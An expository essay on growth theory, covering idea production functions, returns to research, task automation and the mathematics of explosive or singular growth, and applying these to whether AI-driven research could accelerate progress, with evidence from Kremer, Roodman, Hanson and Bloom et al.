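# Automated research and explosive growth: when growth models predict accelerating progress and when they do not

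## How growth theory models the production of new ideas

Growth theory is the branch of economics that studies why living standards rise over decades and centuries. Its central models treat new technology as the output of research, and researchers' time and equipment as the inputs. So far nearly all researchers have been people, and the pace of progress has depended on how many of them a society could train and employ. If machines did the research, better technology would supply more research, which would produce better technology. Progress might then speed up without limit, speed up once, or fade. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, distinguishes much the same outcomes for AI systems that help to build their successors: capabilities may explode, progress may speed up by some fixed multiple, or the gains may fizzle out. Which outcome occurs depends on a few parameters,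 most of which economists defined in the 1990s with human researchers in mind.

### Ideas and objects

The modern theory starts from the distinction between rival and nonrival goods, which Romer (1990) put at the centre of growth in *Endogenous Technological Change*. A good is rival if one person's use of it keeps others from using it, as with a lathe or an hour of a surgeon's time. A good is nonrival if any number of people can use it at once, as with calculus or the design of a drug. Software is nonrival, but the computer that runs it is rival, and so is the programmer's skill, since the programmer can be in only one place at a time. The growth economist Charles Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, summarises the distinction as one between ideas and objects. Labour and machines both count as objects.

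In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes the drive in a $10 million factory with 100 workers. To double its output, the firm builds a second factory and hires another 100 workers, but it doesn't have to design the drive again. Doubling the rival inputs alone therefore doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. If the firm had instead spent 20,000 hours on the design and got a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make, two factories would produce twice as many drives, each with 50% more storage. Doubling all the inputs would therefore triple the total storage. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it occurs whenever the design is both useful and nonrival.

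Increasing returns change what makes people richer. One more computer makes one worker more productive, whereas the first spreadsheet program made any number of workers more productive. Income per person thus depends on the total stock of ideas and not, as with machines, on the stock divided by the number of people. (There is a catch for the inventor. If a firm pays its workers and the owners of its machines what each adds to output, nothing is left to pay for the design, which is why Romer's model gives inventors patents and monopoly profits.)

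### The idea production function

The next step is an equation for how fast new ideas arrive:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the amount research adds to it per unit of time. In the simplest models, output per worker is proportional to A, so doubling A doubles what each worker produces. R is research effort, which for now can be taken as the number of researchers. The constant δ only sets the scale.

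The exponent λ, called the duplication parameter, determines how much faster new ideas are found when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate by only 41%, because some of them repeat each other's work, and doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers.

The exponent β, idea difficulty, governs what past discoveries do to present research. It is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into the growth rate of technology, written g_A:

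g_A = δ R^λ / A^β

When β is zero, the denominator drops out, and a given research staff raises technology by the same percentage every year regardless of its level. When β is above zero, each further percentage point takes more effort than the last. If β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still make researchers more productive in absolute terms, but not by enough to keep the percentage growth rate constant. If β is above 1, even a fixed absolute improvement gets harder as technology advances. Jones (2021) notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that many papers write φ for 1−β, so β = 0 is the same assumption as φ = 1.

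A third number, the returns to research r = λ/β, is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It comes from integrating the equation over time, as Jones does in the 2021 survey. He finds that A^β equals its starting value plus β times the sum of R^λ over all the time since. If λ = 1 and cumulative research effort is large compared with the starting stock, A is proportional to that effort raised to the power 1/β, so doubling the effort multiplies A by 2^(1/β). For other values of λ the exponent is λ/β, provided that research effort has been growing at a steady rate.

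Models of AI research use nearly the same equation. In Ord's version, A is the computational efficiency of AI systems, and the systems themselves supply the research effort. Ord defines r as 1+λ−β, not λ/β.

### A fixed research staff or a growing one

Romer's model is the case β = 0 with λ = 1, so that g_A = δR. A fixed number of researchers then sustains exponential growth for ever, and doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". Romer defended the assumption partly because it was convenient and partly because recent history gave no evidence that research opportunities were running out, but thought data would have to settle whether they eventually would.

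Romer's equation predicts that growth rates rise with the number of researchers. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) found this inconsistent with the record of industrialised countries, where research staffs had grown enormously while growth rates had stayed roughly level. Letting β be positive removes the inconsistency. In the resulting models, called semi-endogenous, research still produces growth, but steady growth requires research effort that keeps increasing.

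Jones also objects to β = 0 on theoretical grounds in the 2019 article. If a fixed staff could raise knowledge by a constant percentage every year, income per person would keep growing even if knowledge were as rival as tractors. Growth would then not depend on nonrivalry, which is supposed to be central to the theory. When β is above zero, sustained growth in income per person does require nonrivalry, because a growing population can build a growing total of ideas or of tractors, but only the ideas can be used in full by everyone.

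How fast does technology grow when β is positive? Economists look for a balanced growth path, on which every quantity grows at a constant rate. For g_A to be constant, R^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, since g_A is proportional to the first divided by the second. If research effort grows at rate g_R, then R^λ grows at λ times g_R, and A^β grows at β times g_A. Setting the two equal gives

g_A = (λ/β) g_R = r g_R

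Growth also returns to this path after a deviation. If technology grows faster than this, A^β rises faster than R^λ and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, R^λ rises faster than A^β and growth speeds up.

If r = 0.32 and research effort grows 4% a year, technology grows 0.32 × 4%, or about 1.3% a year. It then doubles roughly every 54 years, while research effort rises almost ninefold. Both growth rates are realistic. Research employment in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew 4.1% a year between 1981 and 2003, and US total factor productivity (TFP, output beyond what measured capital and labour account for) has grown about 1.3% a year since the 1950s. This agreement is weak evidence for the model, though, because economists infer r from series like these. Jones also attributes only about 1.0 of the 1.3 percentage points to ideas, and the rest is a rough allowance for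 people and capital moving to better uses.

The two models predict different effects from a change in research effort. After 2003, the growth of OECD research employment fell to 2.8% a year. With r = 0.32, this eventually lowers technology growth to 0.9% a year, and if λ is 1, it falls halfway to that rate in about 19 years. If research effort stopped growing, technology growth would halve within 25 years and keep falling, whereas in Romer's model it would stay constant.

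Suppose that a batch of machine researchers doubled research effort overnight, after which effort went back to growing at 4%. Under Romer's equation, technology would from then on grow twice as fast as it otherwise would have. With r = 0.32, progress would speed up only temporarily, leaving technology about 25% above the path it would otherwise have followed and growing at 1.3% as before. On the semi-endogenous view, a one-off addition of machine researchers, however large, cannot raise the long-run growth rate, because that requires research effort to grow at a permanently faster rate.

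### Accumulable inputs

An input is accumulable if a society can add to its stock by setting aside some of its output. Machines are accumulable because an economy that saves a fixed fraction of its income builds more of them as it gets richer. People are not accumulable, because richer societies no longer have more children. In 2015–2020, women in high-income countries had 1.7 children on average, below the two or slightly more needed to keep a population from shrinking.

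Rich countries have kept research effort growing mainly by moving a larger share of the workforce into research. Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in US income per person since 1950. The other sources of growth cannot continue indefinitely, because neither the share of people in research nor the share of life spent in school can exceed 100%. Better training also cannot easily replace more people. Twenty years of education makes a researcher more productive by some fixed amount, and the next generation gains the same amount from its own twenty years, so the average quality of researchers levels off.

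If the number of workers stays fixed, each additional machine adds less than the one before, just as a second computer on the same desk is worth less than the first. Accumulating machines therefore cannot sustain growth without new ideas. But if machines help produce the ideas, this creates a feedback loop. Better technology raises output, some of the output goes into more machines, and the machines add to R. The growth rate g_R, which the calculation above took as given, now depends on A. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on r and on how much of the research machines can do.

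Machine effort can grow faster than human effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that total global research effort is growing by less than 5% a year, and that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. But cognitive labour adds to R only to the extent that it can do the tasks that make up research.

### Tasks, automation and substitution

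Economists represent automation with task models, which break production into many tasks, each done by people or by machines. A standard starting point is Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), which studies innovations that let a job be done with less labour but more capital. Zeira found that only countries with high productivity adopt these innovations.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give a stripped-down version. Until someone automates a task, one unit of labour produces one unit of it, and afterwards one unit of capital can do so instead. Call the fraction of tasks that machines perform the automated share, f. If total output is the tasks multiplied together, each with equal weight, it comes (up to a constant) to

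Y = A K^f L^(1−f)

where K is capital and L is labour. Output per worker then grows in the long run at the growth rate of A divided by 1−f. The division reflects accumulation, since every gain in output pays for more machines, which raise output again. With technology growing 1% a year, a rise in f from one third to one half lifts growth from 1.5% to 2%.

This prediction does not match history. Automation has continued since the Industrial Revolution, yet US growth and the share of income going to capital were roughly stable for most of the twentieth century. One possible reason for the mismatch is the assumption that tasks multiply together, which fixes in advance how well more of one task can make up for less of another.

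The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures exactly this. Formally it is the percentage by which users shift the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of the inputs changes by 1%. An example with two tasks is more telling. Suppose research consists of writing code and running experiments, with equal weight. A team starts with one unit of each and produces one unit of research. Machines then take over the coding and multiply it, while the amount of experimenting stays where it was. The standard formula, with ρ = 1 − 1/σ, is

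research = (½ code^ρ + ½ experiments^ρ)^(1/ρ)

and at σ = 1 it becomes the square root of code times experiments.

| σ | Research with 100 times the code | Research with 10,000 times the code | Any research without experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | No |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | Yes |

At σ = 0.5, more code alone can never raise the team's output above 2. Both tasks are essential and the scarce one sets the limit, which Aghion and colleagues call "weak link" production. Automation can raise the limit a little by freeing researchers who used to write code to run experiments. If the number of experiments doubles as a result, the limit rises from 2 to 4. At σ = 1, the case in the simple version of Zeira's model, both tasks are still essential but output has no limit. At σ = 2, the team could produce research from code alone.

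A value of σ below one also helps explain the historical puzzle. As machines make the automated goods cheaper, spending shifts towards whatever people still have to do. This shift lowers capital's share of income, while further automation raises it. Aghion and colleagues treat σ below one as the natural case for research as well, where the bundle of tasks replaces R in the idea production function. They do so partly because, if σ were above one, human researchers would not be a necessary input, and under fairly general conditions ordinary capital accumulation would make growth explode even with no further automation.

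## Bounded, exponential and explosive growth

Growth can speed up in more than one way, and writers often call all of them "explosive". One equation separates most of the possible paths:

dA/dt = k A^p

A is again the level of technology, k is a positive constant, and p determines how strongly the present level feeds further progress. If the research staff is fixed, the idea production function has this form, with p = 1−β. If better technology also brings in more research effort, p is higher.

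Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of kA^(p−1). As A rises, the growth rate falls if p is below one, stays constant if p equals one, and rises if p is above one.

### What each value of p implies

At p = 1 the solution is the ordinary exponential, A0 e^(kt), where A0 is the starting level. For p above one, collecting the A terms on one side and integrating gives

A(t) = [A0^(1−p) − (p−1)kt]^(−1/(p−1))

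The expression in square brackets shrinks by the same amount every year, and when it reaches zero, A is infinite. That happens at

t* = 1 / [(p−1) k A0^(p−1)]

Since k A0^(p−1) is the initial growth rate, g0, the date is t* = 1/[(p−1) g0]. An economy that starts at 2% growth with p = 2 reaches infinity in 50 years. Its first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the 50 years.

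Every path in this table starts at A = 1 and a growth rate of 2% a year.

| p | A after 10 years | A after 49 years | Growth rate in year 49 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.98 | 1.0% | Straight line |
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 2.22 | 1.3% | Rises with the square of time |
| 1 | 1.22 | 2.66 | 2.0% | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 1.23 | 3.84 | 3.9% | Infinite in year 100 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 50 | 100% | Infinite in year 50 |

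After ten years the highest path is only 4% above the lowest, so a short record says very little about p.

A can grow without limit even as its growth rate falls. With p = 0.5, growth slows from 2% to 1% after a century and to about 0.2% after a thousand years, when A has risen 121-fold, and A eventually passes any finite level. The same is true of every p below one, including negative values. At p = −1, for instance, A rises roughly with the square root of time. A bounded level requires a different equation, such as the logistic dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), in which growth slows toward zero as A approaches the ceiling K.

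Actual productivity may look more like the top row of the table than the middle one. *Is Growth Additive* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026; this is Callum Jones, not Charles) compared two descriptions of TFP across countries and periods, an exponential one in which the expected gain is proportional to the level already reached, and an additive one in which it is the same size at every level. The data favoured the additive description, even when the analysis started from a low prior probability for it. If that is right, percentage growth in TFP tends towards zero while productivity keeps rising for ever. However, p for a fixed research staff cannot be inferred from this result, because research effort was growing over much of the period.

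### Two kinds of explosion

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without limit but are finite on every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite on a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. Type I growth is superexponential, but only Type II growth is explosive in the strict sense.

Their example of Type I is an economy in which machines perform every task in making goods, while the level of technology, A, improves at a steady rate g for reasons outside the model. Output is then A times the capital stock, and if people invest a fraction s of output, it grows at g + sA (ignoring wear and tear). Suppose g is 1% and sA starts at 5%. Output grows 6% a year at first. After 70 years A has doubled and growth is 11%, and after another 70 years it is 21%. The growth rate keeps rising, but output remains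 finite at every date.

Aghion and colleagues interpret the "singularity" predicted by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge as Type II, and the one the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts for around 2045 as Type I.

The equation dA/dt = kA^p has no room for Type I. At p = 1 growth is steady, and at p = 1.001 it already ends in a singularity, although with 2% initial growth that takes 50,000 years. Ord argues that this all-or-nothing behaviour comes from the choice of a power law. Let progress instead follow any positive function of the current level, dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the climb to infinity takes

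t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A0 to infinity

If this integral is finite, there is a singularity, meaning that A becomes infinite in finite time. Otherwise A still grows without limit but is finite at every date. For f(A) = A^p, the integral is finite exactly when p is above one. For f(A) = A log A, the integral grows like log(log A), which has no limit, so there is no singularity even though the growth rate, log A, rises without limit. The solution is a double exponential, A0 raised to the power e^t. Starting from 2, A is about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

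Ord suggests that A log A growth could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as A grows, in proportion to its logarithm. Kurzweil had earlier preferred the same form, partly because it avoids infinite knowledge in a finite world. But the range between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow in this kind of model. Even A(log A)² growth reaches infinity in finite time, and Ord concedes that duplicated research or ideas getting harder to find could easily push progress out of this range.

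Still, the example undermines the common inference that a rising growth rate leads to a singularity. Suppose that some measure of AI capability, A, grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Under the power-law equation, this must be the start of a hyperbola. But if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It rises about 1,300-fold in a year and about three-trillionfold in two. There is no singularity, because the growth rate rises only with the square root of log A, which is too slow to produce one.

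Without an assumption about f, no finite run of data can settle whether there is a singularity, because the integral depends on how f behaves all the way to infinity. A measured p above one is evidence for a singularity, but not strong evidence.

### Feedback loops that take time

A differential equation treats feedback as instantaneous, so each improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, feedback takes time, because a company has to design, train and test an AI system before that system can help to build its successor. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time, and argues that it matters more than the size of the gains.

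If every trip takes a year, only ten fit into a decade. Each adds a finite amount, so A is finite after ten years no matter how steeply the gains rise. The same is true if trips get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, even one second.

For a singularity, the trips must therefore shorten towards zero, and fast enough. Let T_n be the duration of the nth trip and ΔA_n the gain from it. Ord proves that A has a singularity if and only if

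- the sum of all the T_n is finite, and
- the sum of all the ΔA_n is infinite.

The first condition allows infinitely many trips before some finite date. The second ensures that A rises past every level during those trips. Durations of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so they meet the first condition, whereas durations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on fail it because they have no finite sum.

Far exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. Ord gives the example of a loop whose nth trip takes time 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A, which has no singularity even though its gains are almost unimaginably large. He compares it with a loop that does have a singularity, although its nth trip adds only 1/n to A, and takes time 1/n^1.01.

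In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions. Suppose AI systems do the work of doubling computer speeds and themselves run on the faster computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord points out that this toy model leaves out the increasing labour and capital that successive doublings have needed, and the minimum time a factory needs to produce a new generation of chips.

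Ord's theorem shows that a minimum generation time rules out infinite growth in finite time, but it can postpone enormous growth by only a few years. If dA/dt = 0.2A² and A starts at 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity in year 5. If improvements take effect only once a year, A is about 4 in year 5 but about 550,000 by year 10. In the last of those years A rises more than 330-fold, equivalent to doubling every six weeks, although the generation time is still a full year. Ord does not find the result reassuring either, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of AI progress each year.

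The theorem matters more when the gains per trip are modest. If each trip adds a fixed percentage, progress accelerates only while the trips keep getting shorter.

### Ceilings and the choice of measure

Few people who use these equations think that anything real will become infinite. If a model has a singularity, some factor it omits must take over before that date. Often that factor is saturation, the slowing of growth as a quantity nears its ceiling. The ceiling for AI could be the best possible use of a given amount of computing power, but progress might also stall well below that, at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. The idea production function cannot represent any of these limits, because A keeps rising however large β is.

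Speed can also have a ceiling. Some loops in AI development take decades, such as replacing the machines that print the finest computer chips. Others take months, such as improving the main training run of a model, or seconds, such as rewriting the software around a finished model. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly, because each changes only a small part of the system, and the slower ones to each reach a minimum duration.

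Ord derives a plausible sequence of phases from these two limits. At first, human researchers drive exponential progress. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so the growth rate climbs and progress is superexponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, progress is exponential again but much faster. Finally, A saturates. For example, if each trip adds 10% and AI shortens it from a year to a month, growth climbs from 10% a year to 214% and stays there until A approaches its ceiling. A hyperbola might fit the second phase well but predict the third badly. The sequence depends on the assumption that each trip adds a constant percentage, which Ord presents as plausible but does not support with measurements.

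All of this requires measuring A as a number, but AI capability has no natural unit. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. Elo is logarithmic in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so those odds have grown roughly exponentially. The choice of scale can also affect whether growth counts as superexponential. Taking logarithms does not change whether growth has a singularity, however, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

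Other changes of measure can create or remove a singularity. Suppose that an AI system makes errors at a rate of 1% per hour of work, and that its developers lower the rate by 0.1 percentage points each month until it reaches zero in month ten. The average time between errors starts at 100 hours, reaches 1,000 in month nine and becomes infinite in month ten. This is an exact hyperbola with p = 2. Over the same ten months, the share of hours without an error rises steadily from 99% to 100%. Ord warns that the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, behaves somewhat like the time between errors. The time horizon is the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by how long they take a human. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks of the kind tested, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

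### Ten thousand years of acceleration

Economic history offers a test of these ideas because, for most of the past, people were an accumulable input. More food allowed more people to survive, and some of them came up with new ideas. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) models this process with two assumptions.

The first assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Land is fixed, so more people means less output per person. Whenever technology raises income above a certain level, population grows until income falls back to that level. If land accounts for a third of output, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people. The second assumption is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to the number of people, as in Romer's equation with the whole population counted as researchers. Together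 the assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size. This is the growth equation with population in place of A and p = 2.

Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates going back a million years. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year up to 10,000 BC, by 0.04% a year from then until the year 1, by 0.07% until 1600, and by 2% in the 1960s. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. When Kremer estimated the exponent p from the data, the estimates ranged from 1.9 to 2.4.

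Kremer's model can predict acceleration even if ideas get harder to find. With the general idea production function, population growth still accelerates as long as r exceeds land's share of output. Kremer's generous estimate of that share is a third, and the r of 0.32 that roughly matches recent US growth would fall just short of it. If capital also accumulates and land's share is only a tenth, as in another of Kremer's examples, the same r is easily large enough. In a Malthusian world, then, growth could explode even if ideas got much harder to find, because each improvement in technology also increased the supply of inventors.

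Two series that both accelerate will correlate whatever the cause, so Kremer looked for a second kind of evidence. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If people produce ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster because they began with more people.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
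|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | about 0.001 | 0 |

Technology ranked in the same order as land area. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, which mainland Australians had, and the last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer puts the probability of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120. The evidence is useful because it does not rely on a reconstructed history of world population. But it comes from five places that differ in much besides size, and the model fits their ranking better than their population densities. When Kremer set the model to match the Old World's density, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of the estimated density.

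A hyperbola fitted to past growth reaches infinity at a specific date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted one to population and predicted, presumably as a joke, that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, estimated 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and economic output.

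*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) is the most careful attempt. It models gross world product, the total output of the world economy, with random shocks at every moment, so that a plague or a lucky invention alters all later growth. Earlier work mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated the shocks as measurement noise. In Roodman's preferred fit, which starts in 10,000 BC, the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so p is 1.55 in the notation used here. In this fit, the median date for infinite output is 2047, and the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

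That tiny probability holds only if the model is right, and recent data suggest it isn't. If we ignore shocks, the date formula with p = 1.55 requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019 for output to reach infinity 28 years later. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7% a year. Roodman's own checks also cast doubt on the model. Output grew faster in the nineteenth century than the model predicts, and since 1960 it has fallen increasingly far behind the predictions. When Roodman fitted the model to output per person instead of total output, the median predicted date of the explosion was before 6600 BC.

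Roodman does not treat 2047 as a forecast. He argues that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. If a society reinvests part of its output in every input, including people and technology, constant growth requires an exact balance, and without it the inputs either explode or dwindle. Economists usually get steady growth by assuming that some input grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. When Roodman simulated an economy that uses up its natural resources, output shot up as before and then collapsed to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable, both upward and downward, than two centuries of fairly even growth suggest.

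### A smooth curve or a few jumps?

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits the history of rising growth rates with a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before, rather than with a hyperbola. In Hanson's preferred version, the world economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and is moving towards a doubling every 6.3 years under industry. A related version with four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, but it has more adjustable parameters.

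Hanson then estimated that if the next mode is faster than industry by a factor like those of past jumps, the economy would start doubling every one to two weeks, possibly within a century. The abstract of Hanson's final version gives a doubling time of days. The later post *Testing My Growth Model* more cautiously gives a month or less. These figures extrapolate from two or three past transitions, and the industrial figure has already proved a poor prediction. The preferred version had the 6.3-year mode overtaking the older economy in about 2020, yet the most recent doubling of world output took 19 years.

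Choosing between the two pictures would require good data from before 1800, and there are none. Roodman cites a range from a climate-research database that implies population estimates could be wrong by 100% for 10,000 BC and by 75% for the year 1. The many published series are not independent checks on each other, because they copy and adjust earlier figures. For the period before 10,000 BC, Kremer and Roodman both rely on three numbers that the biologist Edward Deevey published in 1960. Hanson rejected these as old speculation and used a newer estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BC. Roodman found that multiplying the land area and density behind the newer estimate gives 9.65 million, and its author agreed that there was probably a mistake. Hanson's hunting mode therefore depends on a number that may be almost twenty times too low.

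Figures for world output are even less reliable because, for most of the period they cover, both Hanson's and Roodman's series are derived from population estimates and an assumption about income. Hanson used the series from DeLong (1998), which inferred ancient incomes from a link between income and population growth that held between about 1820 and the Second World War. Roodman assumed an income of $400 a year in 10,000 BC and let income rise in step with population wherever estimates were missing.

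Kremer has a partial defence. Ancient growth was so slow that even large proportional errors in it are tiny in absolute terms, and absolute errors are what matter for the regression. Three other population series also gave a positive relation. Roodman raised and lowered the old figures by their full margin of error, and the median date moved only between 2043 and 2050. These checks establish that growth was far slower in the distant past than in the twentieth century, which nobody disputes. They are much weaker evidence of how growth changed in between. In Kremer's table, population grew about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 500 BC, when there were 50 to 100 million people, and only 0.04% a year in the first millennium AD, when there were 170 to 265 million.

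Benjamin Garfinkel makes this objection in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. He rejects the claim that growth was proportional to the size of the economy for most of history, and thinks it more likely that growth in each earlier era was irregular and stayed below some maximum rate. Roodman replied that strict proportionality, p = 2, doesn't matter, since any p above one leads to a singularity. He also objected that Garfinkel compares curves without saying how large or how persistent the random errors around them should be, so neither can strictly be said to fit better. But he granted that growth may well have accelerated in bursts. When fitted only to data up to 1700, his model gave about a one in ten chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it actually was.

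Roodman added that growth in bursts can still lead to a singularity. If each new growth mode is a hundred times faster than the last and arrives after a similar number of doublings, the modes arrive faster and faster, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. That follows only if the pattern continues, and the record contains too few bursts to establish one. The history supports the weaker conclusion that growth rates have risen enormously before and could do so again, but it does not support a date for a singularity.

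### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Kremer's data also show when the acceleration stopped. His regression line implies that population, about 4.5 billion at the start of the 1980s, should have grown by 2.3% a year during that decade. It actually grew by 1.8% a year, down from 2% in the 1960s. Prosperity caused this shortfall, whereas the many earlier ones followed disasters such as the Black Death, the Mongol invasions and the Thirty Years' War.

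A fuller version of Kremer's model explains the change. In this version, population growth takes time to respond to income, and it rises with income in poor societies but falls with it in rich ones. While there were few people, technology advanced slowly, population growth kept up, and income per person stayed low. As the population grew, technology advanced faster, until it outpaced the maximum rate of population growth. Income per person then rose permanently, and richer parents had fewer children. Higher wages made time spent raising a child more expensive, and better technology made education more worthwhile, so parents invested more in each child. Average births per woman worldwide fell from 5.0 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in 2015–2020. Demographers call the move from high to low birth and death rates the demographic transition.

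In the feedback loop, people produced ideas, ideas raised output, and output produced more people. The demographic transition broke the last link. Once population no longer rises with technology, the exponent p falls from around 2 in Kremer's simple model to 1−β for a fixed research staff. If β is above zero, progress slows unless something else keeps adding researchers.

In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person went on growing at roughly 1.7%. Roodman takes this as a sign that economists still lack a natural explanation for steady growth. The growing share of workers in research explains part of it since 1950. Machine researchers could restore the feedback from wealth to research, because a richer economy can build more of them.

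## Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

How much machine researchers would speed up progress depends on β, which determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. The best-known estimates come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* compares research effort with results in computer chips, farming, medicine, individual firms and the US economy as a whole. In nearly every case, each researcher contributed less to growth than before, and growth continued because the number of researchers kept rising.

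### Measuring the productivity of research

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. If a seed company once needed ten researchers to raise yields by 2% a year and now needs twenty, research productivity has halved. In Romer's model, where β is zero, research productivity is constant, so a decline is evidence that β is positive.

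Research uses laboratories, computers and materials as well as researchers, so Bloom and colleagues measure research effort from spending instead of a headcount. They divide spending by the average annual earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. Dividing by an ordinary price index would make effort appear to grow even if the same people did the same work for higher pay.

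In their 2017 working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues measure research effort across the whole economy by US investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development (R&D) but also includes software, books, music and films. They calculate that effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while total factor productivity (TFP) growth has fallen by a little less than half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. Most of this fall comes from the rise in effort, so the result doesn't depend on the much-debated slowdown in productivity growth.

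### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

For about half a century, the chip industry has doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. That is steady growth of 35% a year. But each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by 6.8% a year.

US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research on these crops grew much faster. Bloom and colleagues measure this research in two ways. The narrow count covers work on the plants' own efficiency, and the broad count adds crop protection. With four crops and two counts, there are eight series, and research productivity fell in seven of them. The exception is cotton on the broad count, where it rose by 1.3% a year.

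The number of new drugs that US regulators approve each year, a crude measure of medical research output, has shown little trend. Drug companies' research effort rose ninefold after 1970, and approvals per unit of effort fell by a factor of 11 by 2007, then recovered to about a fifth of the 1970 level by 2014. This count gives minor and major drugs the same weight, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at falling death rates from particular diseases. Progress per clinical trial fell by 5.7% a year for cancer as a whole and 7.2% a year for heart disease. Progress per scientific publication fell by only 0.6% a year for cancer. Some of the cancer series rose substantially until the mid-1980s before they fell, so ideas may at first get easier to find in some fields.

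Three case studies could be unrepresentative, so Bloom and colleagues also studied publicly traded US companies, using sales growth as one measure of output. Among 469 firms followed over three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity fell 9.2-fold. Research productivity rose at about 12% of the firms and stayed roughly constant at fewer than 5%. This evidence is weaker than the case studies, because sales can grow for reasons other than new ideas and because the main sample leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank. But when Bloom and colleagues included those decades and counted any growth below 1% a year as 1%, research productivity still fell by 10.3% a year, compared with 11.1% in the main sample.

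### From falling productivity to β

To get β from these figures, divide the idea production function by both A and R. With λ equal to 1, this gives

research productivity = δ A^(−β)

Each 1% rise in A therefore lowers research productivity by about β%, so β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology grows. For chips, β is 7/35, or 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while TFP grew by about 1.5%, so β is a little above 3. The estimate is 3.1 in the published article and 3.4 in the working paper.

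| Technology | Change in research productivity per year | β | r = 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy (TFP) | −5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Chip density | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Soybean yields | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Wheat yields | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Cotton yields | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 | 0.4 at the upper β |
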